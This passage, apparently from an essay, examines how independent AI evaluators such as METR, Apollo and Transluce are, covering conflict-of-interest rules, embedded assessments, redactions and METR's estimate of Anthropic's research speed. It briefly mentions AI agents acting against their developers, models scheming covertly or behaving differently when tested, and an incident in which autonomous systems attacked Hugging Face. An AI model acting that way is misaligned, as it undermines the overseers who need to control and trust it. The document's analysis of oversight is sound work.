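- **Control (2.2).** The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
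- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation.
- **Equity (2.4, third question).** The evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including a stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment (2.4, fifth question).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

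On payment, the Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings. Of the clauses above, only the one on control prohibits a relationship. The others require a policy or a disclosure and let the evaluator decide how to handle a conflict.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how the checklist applies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid METR nothing for the assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

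METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it also disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Both statements were true because the evaluator did not work there yet. A reader who checked only the employment question would have missed the most important career tie in the assessment.

In an earlier example, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and then worked on evaluations and infrastructure for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the report, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not include Cunningham's time at OpenAI. Again, the employment question did not cover it.

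### The gaps Bak-Coleman found

These cases are part of a wider critique that Joe Bak-Coleman published in November and December 2026. His main complaint about AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only current jobs. Scientific journals usually also ask about the recent past, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the past 48 months. Bak-Coleman's other example is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

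Because the field is so young, a large share of AI evaluators would probably have something to disclose if asked about their ties over the past 48 months. Answering would take only a few lines and would exclude nobody. The answers would let readers distinguish someone who left a developer three years ago from someone who left last month and may still hold its shares.

To show how much the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company and also funds the evaluator's organisation through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these ties.

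The general disclosure clause might catch these ties, because all of them are potential conflicts. METR's own test, which considers what a reasonable outsider would think, should also catch them. But both the clause and the test depend on evaluators recognising their own conflicts. METR's two reports suggest that the results are uneven, since METR volunteered the job talks but Cunningham's previous job was missing from the checklist. A specific question about past jobs and current offers would prevent most such omissions.

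AEF-1's clause on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors, so it would not by itself prevent OpenAI from controlling an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The closest real case is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In April 2025 Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round, led by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has also invested heavily in Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

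If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small shareholder often has none. The investment might lead an assessor to be too harsh on OpenAI, because a damaging report could help Anthropic. Under the rules American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned.

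Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. METR names its donors but doesn't say what they own. A disclosure rule could apply only to donors who provide more than, say, 5% of an evaluator's income, and only to their holdings in the companies it evaluates. Requiring every donor to list all investments would be intrusive, and small donors could hardly influence an evaluator.

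His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. Even an evaluator that refuses fees might lose its next invitation after a harsh report. In the repeat-business model, access replaces money as the reward for leniency. METR has experienced some of this dependence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's reasoning, though Anthropic removed nothing. The Forum's letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, but a developer can usually find another reason not to renew an agreement.

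Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because he shows that evaluators have ties and that a checklist omits some of them, but not that evaluators' findings or rules shifted.

### Replies from the evaluators

One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson for METR, which carried out the investigation, told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't establish when he and OpenAI began discussing the position, which is the date that would matter under a rule on job offers. Nothing public suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

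A broader defence is that critics know about many of these ties because evaluators disclosed them. Bak-Coleman takes the example of the job talks from METR's own report, and Gyges quotes METR's statement about its staff's friendships. A less open organisation would have given them less to criticise, so if critics treat every disclosure as proof of corruption, evaluators will disclose less.

This defence works best for the job talks, which METR disclosed alongside its findings. It is weaker for Cunningham and Hewitt, because Bak-Coleman traced their work for OpenAI through their personal websites and a system card. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict. Like the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment, a reader told about the job talks may distrust the whole assessment, including parts that the person in those talks never worked on. METR could reduce that distrust by stating which sections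 such a person worked on and who checked them.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, faced consequences for not disclosing a tie in time. Grants from Open Philanthropy had paid for much of its work, and it also accepted commissions from companies. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

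On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI had paid for the problems or that it had access to most of them and their solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known about OpenAI's funding either. After a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to this in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had forbidden it to reveal the arrangement until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was providing money, and it had not named OpenAI. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have insisted from the start on the right to tell contributors. Some of them might have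 refused to help a developer test, and perhaps improve, its own model.

OpenAI's access also cast doubt on the score. A developer that has the answers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then look better at mathematics than it was. OpenAI had promised not to train on the answers, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

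Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. It set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they began work. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%.

The gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch's 10% is not evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. The case is also a poor example of funding influencing results, because Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and still published the lower score. The harm came from secrecy, which gave people who would have accepted a commissioned benchmark reason to wonder what else Epoch had agreed not to mention.

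This arrangement would have failed AEF-1, the standard published about a year later, because an evaluator cannot clearly disclose its conflicts under a contract that hides its funder. The standard would have been less useful for Besiroglu's next move. In 2025, he and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models. Its natural customers are the developers whose progress Epoch measures.

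### Careers, friendships and shared beliefs

People often move between developers, funders and evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, according to Curi. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which has helped to fund METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman has mapped such connections among the Forum's twelve members, companies and charities.

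This map is evidence that the Forum's members are not twelve independent sources of judgement. If several of them endorse the same standard, their agreement should count for less than agreement among people without such ties. The map is weaker evidence of a conspiracy, because any two specialists in a new subject are likely to have shared an employer or a funder. A similar map of climate scientists or heart surgeons would also show many ties.

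In a report that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. An outside review would be more convincing than METR applying its own policy, but a rule as strict as accounting's could disqualify much of the field.

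Shared offices may deserve more attention than they get. In Kwak's account, cultural capture depends partly on people expecting to meet again, and an evaluator can move offices far more easily than it can find new experts.

Many evaluators and funders also have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and considers AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Curi reports that some critics have singled out individuals at METR for such links. The likely effect of this ideological tie is hard to predict. Someone who expects AI to be catastrophic may read an ambiguous result as a warning, which would make evaluations too alarming. The same person may also trust Anthropic more than its rivals because its founders voice the same fear, and so evaluate it too leniently.

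The IPCC's remedy of mixed teams would suit this kind of tie, if the teams included specialists who think catastrophic risks are overstated. Excluding everyone with links to effective altruism would impose a political test and would not address financial conflicts among those who remained.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators' funding affects their findings. Failure First, a little-known project, counted 55 events bearing on independence at 17 organisations between 2023 and March 2026, including changes in funding, careers and missions, but did not test whether any of them altered a finding. It also estimated, using its own list of what outsiders need to know, that at least 75% of the information needed to judge evaluators' independence was not public.

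Even open organisations keep some information confidential. METR says it sorts information, including some about funding and its relationships with companies, into six confidentiality levels, from public to tightly restricted. Much of this confidentiality protects developers' unreleased models, but it also means that a search of public records will miss some ties. An evaluator with few known conflicts may therefore have fewer conflicts than others, or may publish less about them.

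Critical reports are evidence against such bias. Despite its ties to Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. But bias can be detectable only in the average of many judgements, as it was among the forensic experts, so METR could publish a few critical reports and still be moderately biased across its work as a whole.

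Far too few AI evaluation reports exist to measure bias from developer funding the way researchers measured industry funding bias in drug studies. Suppose half of evaluations without developer funding were favourable, and those with it were 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, matching the risk ratio in Cochrane's review. Researchers would need about 210 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on what counts as favourable, which is harder for a report on loss of control than for a trial of a cholesterol drug.

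Comparing two evaluators with different funders would not make up for the shortage, because the evaluators also use different tests. Comparisons within one organisation are more promising. In 2025, Transluce received more than five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. It could run the same test on both companies' models and hide the developers' names from half of the graders. If the graders who saw the names rated Anthropic's models more favourably than the other graders did, Transluce would have evidence of favouritism, though it would still need to find out whether money, friendship or belief was the cause.

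## Outside assessments inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing after a model was trained and shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this can be too late. Developers use new models internally, often long before release, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

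Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the stage of development that outsiders normally saw, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo does the kind of work it recommends, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

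The outside assessors also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double, but the private version added that it might plausibly be more. Nobody could have found that difference by testing a finished model.

METR neither requested nor received access to try out the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with staff, so it depended on the records being accurate and the staff being frank.

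### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals followed.

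Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed the letter, which sets five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
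- **Different viewpoints.** Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Any redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators keep their funding and face no retaliatory lawsuits if their conclusions are unflattering.
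- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged employees would see for the same work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk candidly with staff one-on-one.

The letter binds no company, and many of its signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these conditions. Still, it gives outsiders something to compare the later agreements with.

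### What the companies agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive information. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

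OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give more detail about each organization's terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for all four assessors. Dashes in the table mark unknown terms.

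| | Who sets the scope | Length and staffing | Payment | Redaction right | Publication delay | Use of staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could decline requests | 11 weeks; about 2.5 full-time staff | None; free tokens | Any non-public information | Report came out a week after the work ended | About 15 interviews |
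| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | – | Ongoing; six staff | None, under METR's general rule | Some sensitive information; no veto | – | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims, with limited access | Four months; six staff | – | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request one | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
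| METR at OpenAI | METR sets priorities within one agreed training run | – | None, under METR's general rule | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request one | – |
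| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | – | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | – |

METR's two arrangements with Anthropic are easy to confuse because they overlapped for about two weeks. METR published its 5 November report under the first, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. The second seems to give Anthropic a narrower right to redact, so the November report is poor evidence of how much Anthropic will remove from later ones.

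OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

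OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had a proposal to work from, though not an established standard. Mowshowitz also concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but was glad of the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge.

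The terms also show how little bargaining power evaluators have. Transluce chairs the Forum, and its chief executive signed the letter calling for highly privileged access. Eight weeks later it accepted a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides what they may see. Transluce presents the pilot as a first step and hopes for broader access in early 2027. It has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a reasonable way to start, but OpenAI could offer the same terms next year, and Transluce would then have to accept them or leave.

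In the pilot, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction removes much of what embedding was meant to add. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee could therefore act on a warning about an unreleased model that the public would not learn about from Transluce's report.

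METR's agreement with OpenAI handles the choice of evidence better. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI still controls access, but using the largest run leaves it less room to pick one it knows went well. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

Apollo will assess whether training rewards models for covertly working against their developer, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test its methods for preventing scheming. This experience should help the team know where to look, but it also gives Apollo a reason to be reluctant to find a problem that its earlier work missed, as Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict.

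Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Such work can make models safer, but it should not count as independent verification of OpenAI's claims.

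### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to publish its main conclusions from the August to October assessment, including its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect.

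Readers can therefore follow METR's methods, examine the evidence it published, and see where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether METR weighed the unpublished evidence sensibly. This is a serious limitation because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team was not unanimous on the main estimate. Another competent group might have reached a different answer from the same documents. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

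The table of gaps is still better than no disclosure, because METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, although they may not know which conclusion it supported. Doctors who read the published antidepressant trials had no way of knowing that so many others were missing. A developer with a broad redaction right could leave in the reassuring evidence and remove the rest. METR's control over its conclusions gives some protection against this, because METR reached them after seeing the full evidence. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic redacted selectively, and the conclusions it left in offered little reassurance.

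Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good safety reason, because a report that explained how to speed up AI research would have added to the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that METR's work is more difficult to verify without the missing material, but defended the cuts as protecting commercially sensitive details. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because both would lead to the same redactions.

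Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In September, before METR's report came out, she argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She pointed out that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An evaluator's overall verdict on such a question depends on many judgement calls.

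Published evidence would let scientists outside the industry make those judgments, and other developers could copy safety practices that worked. It would also expose weak evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly one and few people will notice. Cotra accepted that redactions would sometimes be necessary, but METR's November report shows that even an assessment with unusually good access can fall far short of her aim.

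Showing the evidence to someone in confidence would partly solve the problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company declined on 4 December, citing the risk that public disclosure would help other developers go faster. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could still give the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

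The committee could ask AI specialists with no ties to METR or Anthropic to read the report, since members of Parliament are not specialists in AI research. The specialists could then say publicly whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions, without revealing that evidence. Anthropic would have to trust more people with its secrets. Readers would still have to trust someone's judgment, but they would no longer have to rely on METR's alone.

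### When employees talk to evaluators

Records rarely show what worries a company's staff, so evaluators also need to talk to employees. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators may talk to, although the evaluators can ask it to approve more people. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

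Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a fair argument for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken, know only part of the story or have a grudge, and a published rumour about a safety failure could do real damage. Investigators in other fields also look for confirmation before relying on a single witness, but here the company under assessment supplies it.

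Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the finding without OpenAI's agreement. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to attest to the claim, and OpenAI may be able to guess who talked, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers won't know whether the claim was false, unproven, or true but embarrassing. Apollo could reduce the risk to its source by asking OpenAI to attest to sensitive and routine claims in the same batch.

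Employees' willingness to talk also depends on what they think could happen to them. Around 1 October 2026, about six weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says they had mishandled information, while the researchers say the dismissals had a chilling effect, meaning that people keep quiet about problems for fear of the consequences.

One account concerns what the researchers did, and the other concerns how colleagues would react. To judge the first, an outsider would need to know what information was involved, who received it and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Evaluators could investigate the second by surveying employees anonymously each year about whether they would report a safety problem to an assessor.

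In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators and to let them talk candidly with staff, but the condition on retaliation does not cover the employees who talk to them. This is a gap because an employee may lose their job after a dispute, whereas an evaluator can go back to its own organisation.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks for years at a time, and the law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Nuclear power is an even closer precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has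 arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Unlike an AI company that grants "employee-like access", a nuclear plant's owner cannot choose its inspectors, decline their requests or end the arrangement. The NRC can order a plant to shut down. Federal law also forbids plant operators to punish workers for taking safety concerns to the agency, a protection the Forum's letter lacks. Gyges correctly objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

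Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR's. Examiners can manage without publicity because their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such power over Anthropic and influences the company mainly by publishing. A redaction can therefore weaken METR a great deal, even if it would hardly weaken a bank examiner.

Inspectors with legal powers can still grow close to the people they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failures as a supervisor. Beim reported in 2009 that New York Fed staff had often been too deferential to banks, and one person he interviewed described seeing capture take hold within three weeks. His findings rest on interviews held after a disaster, when people were looking for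 explanations, but they fit Kwak's account of cultural capture.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories in 66 countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before. Some factories may have improved between visits, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. But the result is a reason for caution about sending the same few people to a company year after year.

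Regulators limit this risk with rules on how long inspectors can stay at one site and where they can work next. NRC inspectors can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Senior bank examiners who leave the government must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they recently examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Under a rule like the one for bank examiners, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have moved there straight after the assessment.

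Rotating evaluators wastes more of their knowledge in AI than in nuclear power, because an inspector who leaves one reactor can use much of the same knowledge at the next, while AI developers' internal systems differ and change quickly. METR is small and has already placed six of its staff at Anthropic. It could keep a few people there long enough to understand the company, and have colleagues who have never worked on site review the evidence and sign off on the conclusions. Anthropic would have to agree in the contract to let those colleagues see the unredacted material.

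## How far AI results depend on the method chosen

Another evaluator with full access and no ties to Anthropic could still reach a different number from METR's on-site team, because the estimate depends partly on choices that the data cannot settle. For example, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give quite different answers.

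### One scale for many benchmarks

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, the nonprofit behind FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models over time. A single benchmark would not do, because early models score near zero on a hard one and recent models score near 100% on an easy one. The index gives each model a capability, *C*. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

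1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140 and 150 should score about 50% and 73%, while models at 170 and 180 should score about 95% and 98%. The same ten-point gain in capability raises the score by about 23 percentage points in the middle of the scale but only about 3 near the top, where a few badly written questions could hide it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR warned that models are increasingly reaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.

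*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's index, AECI, follows Epoch's method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. Bot Mutiny gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the redacted evidence, METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

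The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data, assuming the method is right, but not for the choice of method. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic has hardly sped up at all, which the interval alone would seem to rule out.

### Choices that move the number

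Some of the alternatives come from METR and others from outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's figure with an earlier one from an Anthropic system card. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user had Claude redraw METR's published graph with different trend lines.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
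| Without the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| The same jump, with the steeper line starting ten weeks after an early Mythos version | 1.69 |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration was an artefact. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide.

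The redrawn graphs are quick, informal work, and dprkay still thought METR was probably right about the current pace, but suspected it had been closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2. Outsiders could test this because METR was able to publish the graph, although Anthropic had redacted most of the other important evidence.

The set of benchmarks also changes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that this slightly changed the scores of older models. Such small shifts hardly affect a comparison of two models with very different scores, but they matter more for a slope that depends on a handful of recent models.

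A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, accepts that Anthropic sped up but questions the cause. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's pace did not change in this way until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same one-off gain, a year later. METR agreed that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot judge how well METR addressed this objection.

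"Twice as fast" can also describe different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that researchers' labour is only one input to progress. She estimates that for capabilities to advance twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, the underlying research must advance two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. "2 times" in one document and "9 times" in another may therefore express the same estimate.

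### A threshold at exactly two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 would be trivial if Anthropic's safety policy did not contain a threshold at two. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of research, and not extra computing power or some other input, is plausibly the reason.

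In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that the private central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was, if anything, probably too high, but still considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

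METR thought the models in use on 15 July had plausibly crossed this early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little risk. These views are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. In its November filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

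Even an honest developer has a lot of room to choose when it writes such a threshold and then measures itself against it. Anthropic decides which benchmarks enter the index, which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained rate, and how much of the change to credit to AI. The baseline can also change. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, whereas the policy compares progress with an earlier period.

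The policy also doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that it has crossed the threshold. METR's interval, read as a rough guide to probability, implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeded two. A company that waits until crossing is more likely than not would say it had not crossed, while one that thinks a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would have acted, because its cutoff would be about 5%. This is the problem of inductive risk again, and Anthropic could address it by stating the required probability in its policy.

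### Weaknesses in AI tests more generally

Any flaws in the benchmarks that Anthropic's index includes carry over into the index. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings from the previous ten years. The problems included poor documentation, test questions that had leaked into training data, failure to separate real differences from noise, and some benchmarks that did not measure what they were named for. The review collected criticisms, so it cannot show what share of benchmarks have each fault.

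In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, a developer can announce a lead of two percentage points that would disappear if someone ran the test again.

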